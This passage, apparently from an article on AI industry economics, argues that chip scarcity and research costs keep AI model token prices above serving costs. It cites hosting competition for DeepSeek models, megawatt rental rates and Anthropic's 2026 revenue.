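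The market for open-weight models offers a partial test, because many companies sell the same product. Competition lowers prices there, since one host charged half of DeepSeek's own off-peak rate for output from V4.1 Flash. But according to Patel, hosts can still take in more than they pay for compute. When chips are scarce, no host can serve everyone, so even identical models can sell for more than they cost to run.

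Labs with equally good models would also have different costs. Suppose customers need so many tokens that labs must use even chips rented at $40 million per megawatt. Each megawatt must then bring in at least $40 million, so a lab with an old contract at $12.5 million makes at least $27.5 million on it. When that contract expires, the owner of the chips can ask for most of the difference. The labs' profits could then fall to nearly zero while their suppliers' profits grew.

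Prices are unlikely to fall to the cost of serving customers, because labs also have to pay for research. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of revenue at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when the company took in $16.3 billion. Selling the same tokens at cost would have reduced its revenue by 85% and left nothing for research. Labs in that position would have to merge, leave the market or do much less research, and the survivors could then raise their prices.

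The forecast is most plausible if companies with other sources of income keep paying for research anyway. Meta already gives away the weights of some models, and Google can fund its research with advertising revenue. An independent lab competing with them might give up very little by keeping its chips for its own work, because selling tokens would earn very little. But it would also have very little income to rent those chips.
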